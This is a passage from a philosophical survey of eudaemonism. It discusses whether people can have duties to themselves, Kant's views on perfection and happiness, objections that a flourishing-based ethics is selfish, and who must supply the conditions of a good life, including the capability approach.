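Premise 2 seems to have exceptions. Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, pointed out that a man who promises a friend to do something after the friend's death is still bound by the promise, even though the friend can no longer release him. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, replies that such cases don't help the case for duties to oneself, because nobody is alive after their own death to break a promise they made to themselves.

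Kantians have a more general reply. They distinguish juridical duties, which other people may enforce, from duties to care about the right things for the right reasons. A builder can sue a customer who refuses to pay, but cannot demand that the customer pay out of love. Kant explains in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* that other people can force someone to act but cannot force anyone to adopt an end, so nobody has a right to enforce a duty to adopt one. Nobody can waive such a duty either. A man can cancel his neighbour's debt, but he cannot stop mattering as a person, so he cannot release the neighbour from the duty to treat him as someone who matters. If duties to oneself are like this, people cannot release themselves from them, and premise 1 or premise 2 is false, depending on what counts as a right.

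Alison Hills argues against premise 2 by appealing to inalienable rights, which people cannot give up. Many people think the right not to be a slave is one of these. If so, everyone has the corresponding duty, including the person who holds the right. Hills also defends an unwaivable duty to promote one's own well-being, which is much closer to what a eudaemonist needs than a duty not to sell oneself into slavery.

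Muñoz thinks that the Kantians concede too much to Singer. He argues that duties differ from ordinary good reasons because people may demand that others fulfil them, and sometimes use force. Duties that nobody may demand or enforce are, he says, "more like nudges than obligations". This seems too strict. Nobody may force a man to feel grateful to the grandmother who brought him up, but most people would say that he fails in a duty if he feels nothing. Still, the grandmother has a complaint against him. If a duty to oneself carries no right, no power of release and no possibility of enforcement, it is unclear how owing it to oneself differs from simply having it. The Kantian reply therefore defends self-regarding duties better than it defends duties to oneself.

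Muñoz allows that some duties may be too important to waive. Torturing someone for fun wrongs them even if they agreed to it, and a person may have a similar duty not to do severe and pointless harm to herself. He admits he has no theory of why consent fails in these cases. Such a duty would forbid catastrophic self-harm, but it would not forbid a talented person from taking an easy job.

### Duties to one's future self

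Paul Schofield agrees with Singer that a duty does not bind people who can waive it at will. But he argues, first in *On the Existence of Duties to the Self* (2015) and later in his book *Duty to Self* (2021), that people can have duties to themselves that they are in no position to waive. Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, explains the idea with a smoker called Alan, who enjoys smoking and has no symptoms. In twenty years he may be ill, and from that later perspective he could reasonably demand that he had smoked less. He could waive this demand only from the later perspective, which he does not yet have. Schofield treats Alan as one person with different interests at different times, not as two people. In effect, Schofield restricts premise 2, so that people can give up a right only from the perspective that the right protects.

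This explains why someone who ruins their health at twenty may later feel that they have treated themselves badly. It also seems to forbid some sensible choices. Muñoz gives the example of having his wisdom teeth out, which means a few unpleasant hours to avoid worse trouble later. If he cannot waive the objections of his future self, groggy in the dentist's chair, he apparently wrongs himself by making the appointment.

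Kanygina (2021), in *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, illustrates the problem with an operation that would cause a patient 100 units of pain now. Without it, she would suffer 600 units over the rest of her life, spread evenly over ten later perspectives, or 60 units in each. If we compare perspectives one at a time, as Schofield suggests, the complaint from the present one is always bigger, because 100 is more than 60. Having the operation would then be at most a generous sacrifice for her later self, although anyone who looked at her life as a whole would recommend it. Schofield replies that he has not said how demanding duties to oneself are, so they might permit the operation. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, answers that they would then have to be much weaker than duties to other people, since we may not usually operate on one person to spare ten others a smaller pain each.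 Schofield models duties to oneself on duties to others, so he would need to explain the difference.

Another of Kanygina's objections is more damaging to a eudaemonist. Bob decides at fifteen not to exercise, and at sixty he is too heavy to go hiking with his friends. If he had exercised, he would have had a different perspective at sixty, and the disappointed perspective would never have existed, so it is hard to say that his choice made things worse from that perspective. Schofield could reply that anyone of sixty has an interest in being healthy, whatever they did at fifteen. But then Bob's duty comes from the general importance of his health, and the demand from his future perspective adds nothing. Baehni makes a similar point about happiness and about becoming the best version of oneself. These are worth having from every perspective, so there is no particular perspective to which a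 person could owe them.

Schofield also describes duties between a person's roles at a single time. Someone who is a teacher and a chess player may owe it to himself as a player to go to the club, even though he has essays to mark. Baehni objects that a contented monk who lives only for his devotions may have no second role from which to make a demand. In *Duties to the unified self*, Leuenberger (2025) objects to dividing the self at all, because a person has interests that go beyond those of any part. Living well is surely one of these interests, since it concerns how the parts of a life fit together.

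### Duties that people can waive

Muñoz rejects premise 3 because being able to free oneself from an obligation is different from already being free of it. He borrows this point from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who replied to Hobbes that a sovereign who can repeal a law is still subject to it until he does. Similarly, a student who can drop a course by signing a form has to attend classes until she signs it.

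Muñoz also tests Hobbes's remark in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If the symbol ◊ means "it is permissible that", the remark becomes

◊◊*p* → ◊*p*

The argument that self-release is contradictory assumes that anything it is permissible to make permissible is already permissible. Muñoz offers a counterexample. He may ask his neighbour Carol whether he can borrow her bicycle, and he may ride it once she agrees, but it does not follow that he may take it without asking. Self-release is therefore not a logical contradiction.

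Asking Carol is a separate act from riding away on the bicycle, but a person who decides to break a duty to herself seems to release herself by deciding. If so, she can never break it. Muñoz accepts that such a duty gives no reason to comply, but thinks it may still be a duty. He compares it to a promise to collect a friend from the airport when the friend would happily find another way home. The promise gives the person who made it a reason not to leave the friend waiting, but no reason to drive there instead of phoning to be released.

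Schaab thinks this concedes too much. In one of Schaab's examples, a painter named Francis finishes his masterpiece, destroys it because his brother makes fun of it, and afterwards blames himself. His self-blame makes sense only if he had a duty-based reason to keep the painting, because we can blame people only for doing what they had conclusive reason not to do. Schaab also points out that the airport promise lapses only if Muñoz phones. If he just stays at home, he has broken it.

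Elsewhere Muñoz uses waivable duties to oneself to explain why a woman may refuse to let her arm be crushed to save a stranger. She has a right against herself not to be harmed, and she has chosen not to waive it. Schaab calls this defence circular, because she has the right only as long as she is unwilling to make the sacrifice, and that unwillingness is what the right was supposed to justify. Even if the defence works, it shows only that people are permitted to look after themselves, while eudaemonists like Norton want to show that they are required to.

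Kanygina also rejects premise 3, but she argues that people often fail to release themselves. Releasing someone from a duty is like giving consent, and it works only under certain conditions. A debtor still owes the money if a drunk or confused creditor told him to forget it. Kanygina thinks that a valid release, including a release of oneself, has to be autonomous, meaning that the person would endorse it on reflection. Linda, who has diabetes, craves cake and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. She knows the risks, but she is being weak-willed and careless. Her decision to eat it does not release her from her duty to look after her health, so she violates the duty, and Kanygina thinks that her later guilt is appropriate. By contrast, a scientist who knowingly injects herself with an experimental drug because she thinks a breakthrough is worth the danger may have released herself,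 while a medical student who does the same to impress his colleagues has not.

If every considered decision counted as a release from a duty to oneself, nobody could violate such a duty on purpose. Kanygina therefore leaves open whether autonomy is enough. She thinks someone might be permitted to accept lasting brain damage to save a battalion of soldiers, but doubts they would be permitted to do so to save somebody's finger. On that view, whether a release is valid depends on the importance of the harm as well as the will of the person giving it, so the duty looks less like a debt and more like an ordinary self-regarding duty.

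Schaab limits release in another way, by tying duties to a person's roles. Suppose a man owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper. He cannot waive this duty simply because he wants to play video games, since he does not have that desire as a philosopher. Schaab argues that Schofield in particular should accept this. A duty that binds us to a future self would still bind if the future self could waive it by time travel or telepathy. It should make no further difference if both perspectives belong to the same person at the same time. Kanygina objects that a role does not make its own demands legitimate. A gambler may feel that he owes it to himself as a gambler to place one more bet, and something other than the role has to explain why he has no such duty.

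Kanygina's account is the most convincing of these replies because it explains how someone could fail in a duty to themselves without dividing them in two. But it does not show that such duties exist. Singer could say that Linda has been foolish and feels the guilt people feel when they break a resolution. The account would also excuse a good deal, since a violinist who gives up playing after careful thought may well have released herself from the duty, although one who lets her playing lapse out of laziness has not.

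### Kant on perfection and happiness

Even if people can owe things to themselves, well-being may not be one of them. Kanygina (2018), in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, argues that the value of persons gives each of us two standing duties to ourselves, one of self-respect and one of well-being. Kant accepted the first but rejected the second.

Kant thought that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists his duties to oneself, which include cultivating one's talents, being honest about one's own worth, not drinking too much and not being servile. He counted flattery, begging and even falling into poverty as servility. Kant told his students that duties to oneself "have nothing to do with well-being and our temporal happiness". Timmermann's *Kantian duties to the self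 explained and defended* (2006) makes the milder claim that these duties typically affect a person's well-being, but that this is not what makes them duties.

Kant uses "happiness" to mean the satisfaction of all of a person's inclinations together, which is not what Aristotle meant by eudaimonia. Someone who develops her talents and refuses to grovel is already doing much of what eudaemonists recommend, and Kant would say that she has a duty to do it. He disagrees with them mainly about why. In his preface he attacks "the eudaemonist", who says that people do their duty for the sake of the satisfaction it brings. Kant finds this circular, because people can feel that satisfaction only after recognising something as their duty and doing it. This is a good objection to being virtuous for the sake of the feeling it brings, but it does not apply to Aristotle, who thought that acting virtuously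 is itself a large part of living well.

Kant denies that people have a duty to pursue their own happiness because they already want it "unavoidably". In his view, a duty constrains people who might prefer to do something else, so there can be no duty to do what everyone does anyway. He does allow an indirect duty to look after one's own happiness, because people who are anxious or in need are more easily tempted to do wrong. His example is a man with gout who is deciding whether to enjoy himself now and suffer later. Kahn, in *Kant and the duty to promote one's own happiness*, develops the example using Sir Leicester Dedlock, a gouty baronet from Dickens's *Bleak House*. Sir Leicester can have sausage and ham tonight or a bowl of porridge. If he chooses the sausage, he will be in pain tomorrow and may be rude to the servants. Kant's indirect duty requires him to eat the porridge, chiefly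 for the servants' sake.

### A direct duty to pursue one's own happiness

Kahn argues that Kant should have accepted a direct duty. He first shows that people do not unavoidably pursue their happiness in any sense that would help Kant. Kant insists that people can give up happiness when duty requires it, as Thomas More did in accepting execution. Kant might mean only that everyone is inclined to be happy, but everyone is also inclined to preserve their life, and he still thinks people have a duty to do so. People can also neglect their happiness when duty does not require it, as the man with gout does when he gives in to a single strong desire.

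This removes Kant's reason for denying the duty, but does not show that the duty exists. To show that it does, Kahn imagines two friends, Carstone and Clare, at an amusement park. They go on all of Carstone's favourite rides and eat at all of his favourite stalls, because Clare thinks his happiness matters more than hers and presses for whatever he prefers. He has not bullied her, it is not his birthday, and she has a nice day. Kahn argues that she still makes a moral mistake, because all rational beings have equal worth and one way of valuing people is to care about their happiness. Clare is wrong to treat her own happiness as less important than Carstone's, just as he would be wrong to treat it that way.

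Kahn's argument is persuasive about Clare, but it depends on comparing her with Carstone. A man who lives alone on a hillside and takes no interest in his own happiness does not rank himself below anybody. Kahn thinks the man also devalues himself, but the amusement park example gives little support for this, since he may just care more about his sheep or his prayers. The duty is also modest, because it only requires people to give their own happiness its proper weight, and someone who does this may still be unhappy through bad luck.

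Jeske (1996), in *Perfection, happiness, and duties to self*, departs further from Kant, almost reversing his scheme. She defends duties to promote one's own happiness and the perfection of others, but denies any duty to promote the happiness of most others. Kahn's argument cannot support this, because it relies on everyone's happiness being equally important. Jeske's view requires that people have a special relation to themselves, as they presumably do to the few others whose happiness they have a duty to promote. Kant objected to a duty to perfect others because he thought that people's perfection consists in setting their own ends, which nobody can do for them. But a teacher can help a pupil to do this, so there may be a duty to assist.

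Eudaemonists separate happiness from perfection less sharply than Kant or Jeske does. A pianist who plays superbly but hates playing is missing part of a good life, and so is one who enjoys playing but never tries to improve. A duty to flourish would have to cover both enjoyment and development, but Kant and Jeske each make only one of these a person's duty to pursue for themselves.

### If Singer is right

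Even if all the replies to Singer fail, ancient eudaemonism is unaffected, because it never included a duty to flourish. Singer can agree that people who neglect their own good have excellent reasons to live differently.

Many duties to develop oneself would also remain, because people owe them to others. A surgeon has to keep her hands in good condition for her patients, and parents have to look after their health for their children. But these duties extend only as far as other people's claims. The surgeon's patients have no claim on whether she reads novels or has friends, and a person with no dependants and few commitments might owe very little self-development to anyone.

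Norton could instead say that people have a duty to realise their excellences but do not owe it to anybody. Singer's first premise applies only to duties that people owe to someone, so his argument does not rule this out. This view would also suit Norton's theory, in which the claim comes from the potential worth itself. But he could no longer say that people who waste their gifts wrong themselves. He would have to rely entirely on the step from potential worth to obligation, which was already the weakest part of his argument.

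Singer's view can also account for what a friend means by telling someone that they owe it to themselves to leave a miserable job. On his reading, it means that the person is free to leave and would be foolish to stay, which may be all the friend meant.

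## Whether the responsibility to flourish is selfish

Even if people can have a responsibility to live well, a morality based on one's own flourishing may seem selfish. Critics make three charges, which writers often treat as one. One is that eudaemonists tell people to put themselves first. Another is that they give the wrong reason for helping others, because they think people should help their friends in order to live well themselves. A third is that they cannot make sense of real self-sacrifice, in which someone gives up their own good for another person's.

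### Putting oneself first

The commentator W. F. R. Hardie described a common criticism of Aristotle's virtuous man, that he is "a calculating egoist whose guiding principle is not duty but prudence". This criticism fails if it is about how virtuous people behave, because generosity and justice mostly benefit others, and Aristotle says that a decent person does many things for his friends and his country and will die for them if necessary. D'Souza (2017) notes in a doctoral thesis that sophisticated critics accept this.

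The charge of selfishness has more force against a responsibility to develop one's own talents, because doing so takes time that other people may need. Suppose a man works on his novel every evening while his young son is ill and asking for him. A eudaemonist can say that this man is not living well, however good his novel is. This is surely right, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it without first judging that the child's need matters more than the book.

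A morality that ignored one's own good would be no better. The early twentieth-century Oxford philosophers H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross held that people have a duty to promote other people's pleasure but not their own. In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2010) generally defends Prichard but accepts that this view has an absurd consequence. A woman who could either enjoy 1,000 units of pleasure herself or give others 9 would have to give the 9. Hurka would add a moral permission to pursue one's own pleasure, which people can weigh against their duties to others. She could then take 9 units for herself instead of giving others 10, but not instead of giving them 1,000.

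Some concern for oneself is therefore not selfish. But a permission is weaker than the responsibility Norton defends, because Hurka thinks the woman does nothing wrong if she never uses her permission.

### The wrong reason for helping

In a 1912 essay, reprinted in his *Moral Writings* (2002), Prichard argued that moral philosophers go wrong when they try to explain why people should do their duty. He held that we ought to pay a debt because we incurred it, and that we need no further reason. If a philosopher tells us that keeping our promises will make us happy, Prichard says, this "only makes us want to keep them" and does not show that we ought to.

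Prichard later claimed that by "good" Aristotle always meant whatever brings the agent pleasure. Most scholars think that J. L. Austin refuted this reading, although *Prichard's Heresy* (2011) argues that the issue is more complex. Hurka thinks the objection holds even if Prichard misread Aristotle. Suppose that acting virtuously is itself part of living well. On the usual interpretation, Aristotle would say that the ultimate reason to relieve another person's pain is that doing so from the right motives makes the helper's own life better. Hurka thinks the reason is that it makes the other person's life better. He calls the Aristotelian view "egoistic at a deeper level", because it ultimately bases all of a person's reasons on their own good.

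D'Souza illustrates the point with two friends, one of whom slips on black ice and cuts her leg deeply. The other should take her to hospital, and should do it mainly for her sake. D'Souza also reports a second argument from Hurka, that people should care about goods in proportion to how good they are. Human flourishing is equally good in everyone, so caring much more about one's own is the vice of selfishness, and caring much less about it is a vice Hurka calls self-abnegation.

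Eudaemonists can resist the second argument, since many people think it reasonable to care more about one's own life or children than about strangers. The first argument is harder to resist because it doesn't assume that everyone's good counts equally. It applies most clearly to Den Uyl and Rasmussen, who, according to *Individualistic Perfectionism and Human Nature*, hold that all of a person's values and reasons ultimately rest on that person's own flourishing.

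### Norton's reply

Norton considers the choice between egoism and altruism false, because an excellence worth realising is also valuable to other people. A doctor who loves medicine and practises it well benefits herself and her patients by the same work. This is a good reply to the charge that eudaemonists put themselves first, but it does not answer Hurka, because it explains who benefits from the doctor's work and he is asking why she should treat her patients. A baker and his customers both gain when he sells them bread, even if he cares only about the money.

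Norton is more helpful when he treats the feeling of eudaimonia only as a sign and argues that the proper aim of living is to realise something of worth. On this view, the doctor has reason to develop her skill because the skill has worth, not because it benefits her, so her reason is not egoistic even at Hurka's deeper level. But the worth of her skill is still the wrong reason for treating a particular patient. Someone with a burst appendix needs an operation, and that is reason enough to operate, whether or not the surgeon has any excellence to realise.

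This defence also makes it less clear why people should give priority to their own potential. Suppose a gifted pianist could pay for the lessons of five equally gifted children by giving up her own. Norton would say that only she can realise her potential, but the same is true of each child, and the children cannot realise theirs without lessons. If worth is all that matters, it seems she should pay for the children's lessons. Something other than worth would have to explain why she may keep her own.

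### Acting for a friend's sake

Most defenders of eudaemonism reply to Hurka that virtuous people do help their friends for their friends' sake. Julia Annas develops this reply in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). D'Souza (2018) examines two of her arguments in *The Self-Absorption Objection and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*.

Her first argument is that virtue cannot be a means to happiness if people do not know in advance what happiness is. Someone raised to think happiness consists in being rich may change his mind as he becomes a better person. D'Souza replies that people can be unsure what their happiness consists in and still choose virtue as their best chance of getting it. Their ultimate motive would then be their own happiness, however vague their idea of it.

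Annas also compares virtue to a skill. Beginners ask what a brave person would do. Brave people see that others are in danger and help them without thinking of their own happiness, much as an expert pianist plays without thinking about which key to press. D'Souza accepts that this removes egoism from a person's motive at the moment of acting. But he thinks people also have an underlying motive, which explains why they became and remain virtuous. He argues that this motive must be egoistic, because Annas holds that a person's final reason for acting is their own happiness.

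Mark LeBar, another defender, separates two standpoints. In the standpoint people take towards each other, the reason not to steal from someone is that it would wrong them. When people think about their lives as a whole, they have reason to be the sort of person who treats others this way, because they cannot live well otherwise. LeBar says reasons of the first kind have their own authority. If he is right, Hurka gets the explanation he wanted, but the thief's flourishing is no longer needed to explain why theft is wrong.

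Price (2012), in *Aristotle on virtue*, reads Aristotle in a way that makes it easier to combine the motive of helping someone else with the motive of acting well. On this reading, a man who risks his life to save someone else's does both for the sake of acting well. In this situation, acting well consists in the rescue and is not a separate reward for it. Nor does it make sense to ask whether he also acts well for the other person's sake, since this would only repeat his motive for risking his life.

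Price thinks everyone who takes morality seriously has this kind of concern with their own conduct. When the oligarchs known as the Thirty ruled Athens, they ordered Socrates and four others to fetch a man called Leon for execution. The others went, but Socrates walked home. He could have been killed for refusing, and his refusal did not save Leon. He refused because he was unwilling to commit an injustice himself, and it would be odd to call that selfish.

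Price's reading seems the best reply to Hurka, although Price does not claim it fully rebuts him. If acting well means responding properly to whatever matters in the situation, then the other person's danger makes the rescue right. Eudaemonists usually say that acting well is also good for the person who does it. On Price's reading, this may be true, but it is no longer the reason for the rescue.

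Hurka makes a similar charge against virtue ethicists who do not make flourishing the main goal. He thinks people who act to exercise or express their own virtue are self-indulgent. Um (2023) replies that a virtuous activity is a single whole made up of the person's virtue and the thing it is directed at, and so rejects the way Hurka compares the value of the two.

### Whether virtuous people must forget the theory

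Some critics use Annas's reply as an objection to her view. If virtuous people do best when they don't think about their own flourishing, eudaemonists seem to be advising people not to think about the foundation of eudaemonism. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing. Michael Stocker argued that a good life requires harmony between a person's motives and the reasons that justify their actions. The virtue ethicist Christine Swanton thinks this harmony is missing if the point of the virtues is to benefit the person who has them but that person must act for other reasons.

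Annas accepts that virtue is self-effacing, but only in the way that a skill is. Pianists stop thinking about fingering because they have mastered it, but they can still explain it to a pupil. She also expects virtuous people to be able to explain why they live as they do, so nobody has to hide the theory from themselves.

The comparison with skill is fair only up to a point, because some explanations spoil an act of friendship, whereas a pianist's explanation does not make the music worse. Suppose a woman visits a friend in hospital and tells him she came because she was worried about him. If she adds that her ultimate reason was to live well herself, he may reasonably wish she had not come. He would have no complaint if she meant only that her life would be worse without friends.

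D'Souza concludes that eudaemonists should stop treating a person's own eudaimonia as the ultimate reason for everything that person does. In his view, virtuous people choose a life of virtue because it is the human good, not because it is good for them. This removes the egoism, but it gives up a claim that many eudaemonists consider essential. Daniel Russell, for example, objects that being a good specimen of humanity is different from having a life that is good for oneself.

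### A rescuer who dies saving strangers

A woman of thirty is walking past a hostel when it catches fire. She rescues three strangers, goes back for a fourth and is killed. Nobody would have called her a coward if she had waited for the fire brigade.

A eudaemonist who thinks that people should always do what is best for their own flourishing must say that a rescuer who died saving someone either made a mistake or did what was best for herself. Aristotle sometimes seems to accept the second. He says that a good man would prefer a year of noble life to many years of humdrum existence. This implies that the rescuer gained more than she lost, which seems strange. But in his discussion of courage, Aristotle also says that death is especially painful to a virtuous man because his life is so well worth living, which makes her death sound much more like a sacrifice.

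A more moderate eudaemonist could say that she chose the best life still open to her, since she could not have lived well after failing to act. This may be true of a soldier who can survive only by betraying his comrades, but it is not true of her, because waiting outside would not have been disgraceful and she might have had another fifty years in which to be brave and generous.

The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse compares virtue to a healthy regimen. A doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking is right even if the patient later gets lung cancer. Similarly, virtue may be the best policy for someone who wants to flourish, although it sometimes turns out badly. This helps explain why the rescuer had reason to become brave. But she could see that going back in might kill her, and someone who follows a regimen only for their health will drop it when it looks likely to kill them.

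The most believable account is that she gave up her own flourishing for the sake of strangers and acted admirably. Eudaemonists can accept this if they say, with Price, that she aimed at acting well, without supposing that she would be better off. But they must then give up the claim that a person's own good is the final reason for everything that person should do. Norton can add that the strangers had potential worth too. He would then have to accept that something else mattered more than her responsibility for her own development, which her death ended.

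### A cruel man who is content

A landlord enjoys frightening his tenants. He is rich and healthy, sleeps well, and has friends who find his stories funny. A hedonist would say that his life is going well for him, and so would most desire theorists. A eudaemonist has to disagree, and cannot do so by appealing to hidden loneliness or anxiety, since we can suppose he has none. Hursthouse's comparison does not help either, because some smokers live to ninety in good health, and the landlord may be like them.

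Annas gives a more direct answer in *Virtue ethics and the charge of egoism* (2007). She denies that virtue ethicists ever meant to start from an idea of flourishing that their critics share. In her view, claims about flourishing already include claims about virtue, so virtuous people and others will disagree about who is flourishing. The landlord is missing part of a good life whether he notices or not, and a eudaemonist would say the same of a contented user of the experience machine.

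This answer helps meet the charge of egoism by making virtue look less like a means to something else. But it gives the landlord no reason to change that he would recognise. It is also open to the objection that cruelty can be morally bad without being bad for the cruel person. Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* counts virtue as one good alongside others, including pleasure, knowledge and achievement. On such a view, the landlord lacks something important but may still be doing fairly well overall.

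The more virtue counts towards a good life, the worse off the landlord is, but the less the rescuer lost by dying young. The Stoics thought virtue was the only good, so they would have to say she lost nothing good. If virtue is one good among many, she lost a great deal, but the landlord may have a better life than most of his tenants. Aristotle can say both that she made a real sacrifice and that the landlord lives badly, because he thinks virtue is necessary for eudaimonia but not sufficient. This is the most plausible combination, though neither case provides an argument that virtue is necessary.

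Norton would also say that the landlord is failing in his responsibility to develop his own excellence. Perhaps he is, but this is a minor complaint against a man who terrifies people in their homes. He should stop because of what he is doing to them, and that reason would hold even if cruelty were good for him.

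## Who must supply the conditions for a good life

A girl with a gift for mathematics who grows up in a village without a school may never discover her gift. Norton believes she ought to develop it, but her duty does not automatically give anyone else a duty to provide a school, even though it seems that somebody should. Some eudaemonists largely agree about what a good life is but disagree about what people owe one another so that everyone can lead one.

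### From responsibility to entitlement

Norton argues that people have rights because they have responsibilities.

1. Everyone has a moral responsibility to discover and develop their potential excellences.
2. "Ought" implies "can", so people must be able to do whatever they have a responsibility to do.
3. Self-development has necessary conditions, and individuals cannot supply all of them for themselves.
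4. So everyone has a right to the conditions they cannot supply, and society must provide them.

These rights include subsistence, by which he means adequate food, shelter, clothing and basic health care. They also include protection from interference, an education for children, and chances for adolescents to try different kinds of work. People should supply what they can for themselves, as long as this does not hinder their development. A musician who grew her own food and mended her own car would make very little music, so it is better for her to earn money by playing and pay others for these things. The family, the community, the workplace or the state should provide what people cannot supply for themselves.

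Norton insists that society owes people "conditions of the exercise of individual responsibility", not benefits or satisfactions. He thinks a person's well-being consists mainly in a developed character, which nobody else can give them, so he dislikes the word "welfare" for programmes such as unemployment compensation. This distinction helps him answer the objection that governments work by coercion, while self-development has to be voluntary. A voluntary activity can have involuntary conditions, just as a town can make its residents pay for a library without making any of them read.

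He thinks that deriving rights from responsibilities also limits those rights. People can claim any number of things, but they have a right only to what they need and can use in meeting their serious responsibilities, and nobody can take on more than a few of these. He applies this limit to property as well, and guesses that an inheritance of $100,000, in 1990 money, does the heir about as much harm as good, and that one of $500,000 does more harm than good. Klosko criticizes him for saying almost nothing about the economic consequences of his proposals for education and work.

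The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 4. If "ought" implies "can", and the girl cannot develop her gift, then she has no duty to develop it, but it does not follow that anyone must build a school. Similarly, a man who cannot pay his debts has no right to make his neighbours give him the money.

Norton tries to prevent this by distinguishing two senses of "can". In the first, everyone can develop themselves, because human beings have that ability. In the second, circumstances such as poverty may stop them. He says the responsibility depends only on the first sense, so poverty does not cancel it. But then the girl already "can" in the sense that matters, and the principle gives her no claim to a school. At one point he writes that "ought" implies "ought to be able to". This would give her that claim, but it is what he needs to prove.

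His better argument is that everyone needs things that others have learned to make or do. This gives the villagers a good reason to educate the girl, though it would give them less reason to educate a child whose gifts were of little use to others.

A simpler approach bases the right on the girl's own good. Raz, in *Nature of Rights*, says that someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. She therefore has a right to schooling if her interest in it is important enough to justify placing that duty on others, whether or not she has a duty to use what she learns. People will disagree about which interests are important enough, but learning to read is surely one of them. This approach also deals better with people who have little left to develop. A man with three days to live has a claim to pain relief, and it would be strange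 to say that he has it because he needs relief to meet his responsibilities.

### A child's education

Education is the clearest example of a condition that people cannot supply for themselves, because small children cannot pay for it or choose it. Norton accepts that adults must decide for them, but holds that any such authority must help the people under it outgrow their need for it, and is illegitimate if it keeps them dependent or makes them more so. This would count against a father who discourages his grown son from learning to manage money, and against a state benefit that people lose entirely as soon as they earn anything.

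The same test applies to what schools teach. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers identify each child's nature early and train the child for a suitable role. Norton admires the aim but thinks nobody can do this, since young children's beliefs and preferences come mostly from the adults around them. A school that trained the children of farm workers only for farm work would take away choices they have not yet been able to make. But leaving them alone would not be enough either, because they will need knowledge and skills to choose well.

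Many liberals who are not eudaemonists would agree. Hall, in *Origins and Departures*, quotes John Locke's remark that children are not born in a state of freedom and equality but are born to it. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2021) reports that liberal theorists have accepted parental authority insofar as it leads children towards independence. More radical critics, such as John Holt, wanted children to have full rights as soon as they wanted to use them.

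Norton argues that compulsory schooling is compatible with people's freedom to use or ignore the conditions society provides, because coercion means overriding someone's self-direction and children do not yet have this capacity. This is plausible for a child of six, but much less so for one of fifteen. Norton himself thinks adolescents spend too long in classrooms, and suggests apprenticeships, a national youth service and courses that alternate study with work.

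### Whether the state should only protect self-direction

Rasmussen and Den Uyl (2005), in *Norms of Liberty*, have a similar view of flourishing but want the state to do much less. They point out that people flourish in very different ways, while the law applies to everybody. A law that promoted one form of flourishing would therefore favour some citizens over others. But every form involves self-direction, so they conclude that the law should protect the possibility of self-direction and leave the rest to individuals. It should do this through rights to life, liberty and property, which require other people only not to interfere.

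Such principles, which they call "metanorms", regulate the conditions in which people can act morally but do not guide them in how to live. They deny that social justice, as people normally understand it, is a metanorm. On their view, the villagers must not stop the girl from studying, but she has no right to make them pay for a school. A villager who cared nothing about her education might be living badly, but would not be violating her rights.

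Tosi is not convinced that metanorms should support only rights against interference. He asks why, if people have reason to secure and maintain the possibility that others will flourish, they don't also have reason to promote it. He finds it implausible to answer that flourishing consists simply in using one's practical wisdom, so that other people can help only by not interfering. Many good lives depend on external goods, he argues. For example, entrepreneurs, whom Rasmussen and Den Uyl treat as moral heroes, need capital.

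Rasmussen and Den Uyl could reply that helping one person flourish often means interfering with another. A farmer who pays a tax for the school has less money for his own plans, whereas everyone can leave everyone else alone at the same time. The tax is a real cost to the farmer, but Norton borrows the philosopher Henry Shue's argument that even rights against interference require governments to maintain agencies that protect them, which also costs money. If the state may tax the farmer to pay for a constable who protects the girl's self-direction, it is hard to see why taxing him for a school must be wrong in principle. Someone who cannot read, or who spends all day looking for food, also has very little self-direction to protect.

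Tosi's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the state should only protect, but it does not settle how much the state should provide. The case for providing a village school is stronger than the case for providing a concert piano to every talented child, because almost any life goes better with an education and only a few need a piano.

### The capability approach

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have proposed using capabilities to decide what people should have. They define a capability as a real opportunity to do or be something one has reason to value, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in community life. Sen began to develop the idea in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", in which he criticised theories that compare people's lives only by their resources or their satisfaction.

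Resources are a poor guide because people differ in what they can do with them. A bicycle gives most people a way to get to work, but not someone who cannot use their legs. Two people on the same income may have very different opportunities if one must spend a third of it on a wheelchair and taxis. Sen also distinguishes opportunities from what people do with them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could have a meal at any time.

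Sen has declined to set a fixed list of important capabilities because he thinks communities should choose them through public discussion. Nussbaum has a list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, friendship and other social ties, play, and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. The list owes a good deal to Aristotle, but she wants governments to give adults the opportunities and let them decide whether to use them. For example, a citizen with plenty of opportunity for leisure may choose to work all day. She allows more compulsion for children, since they need to exercise some capacities to have them as adults.

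This is close to Norton's distinction between conditions and satisfactions, although Nussbaum bases her entitlements on human dignity instead of a duty to develop oneself. The difference matters when someone does not use the opportunity. Norton regards subsistence as an inalienable right, but he expects recipients to exercise their responsibility in return. He cautiously approves of "workfare", which makes claimants work for their benefits, provided claimants can explore and choose among many kinds of work. Workfare requires someone to judge whether claimants are trying hard enough, and officials who know little about a person's life may judge badly.

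The approach also makes it hard to separate questions about fair shares from questions about the good life. Evans (1992), in *The Concept of Self-Realization in Political Theory*, accepts that inequality bars vast numbers of people in rich countries from any reasonable form of good life, and that discussing self-realisation before dealing with this might seem complacent. But he suggests that how a society removes injustice may depend on what sort of life it thinks people should be able to lead afterwards. Nussbaum's list supports this, because nobody could justify including play on it without some idea of why play is good for people.

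### People who have learned to want little

Satisfaction is a poor guide because people often adjust their wants to what they can get. Philosophers call these adjusted wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Sen's best-known example comes from a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. The widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they had learned not to see their condition as something to complain about. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The owners never promoted women to the better-paid work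 of moulding bricks, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were.

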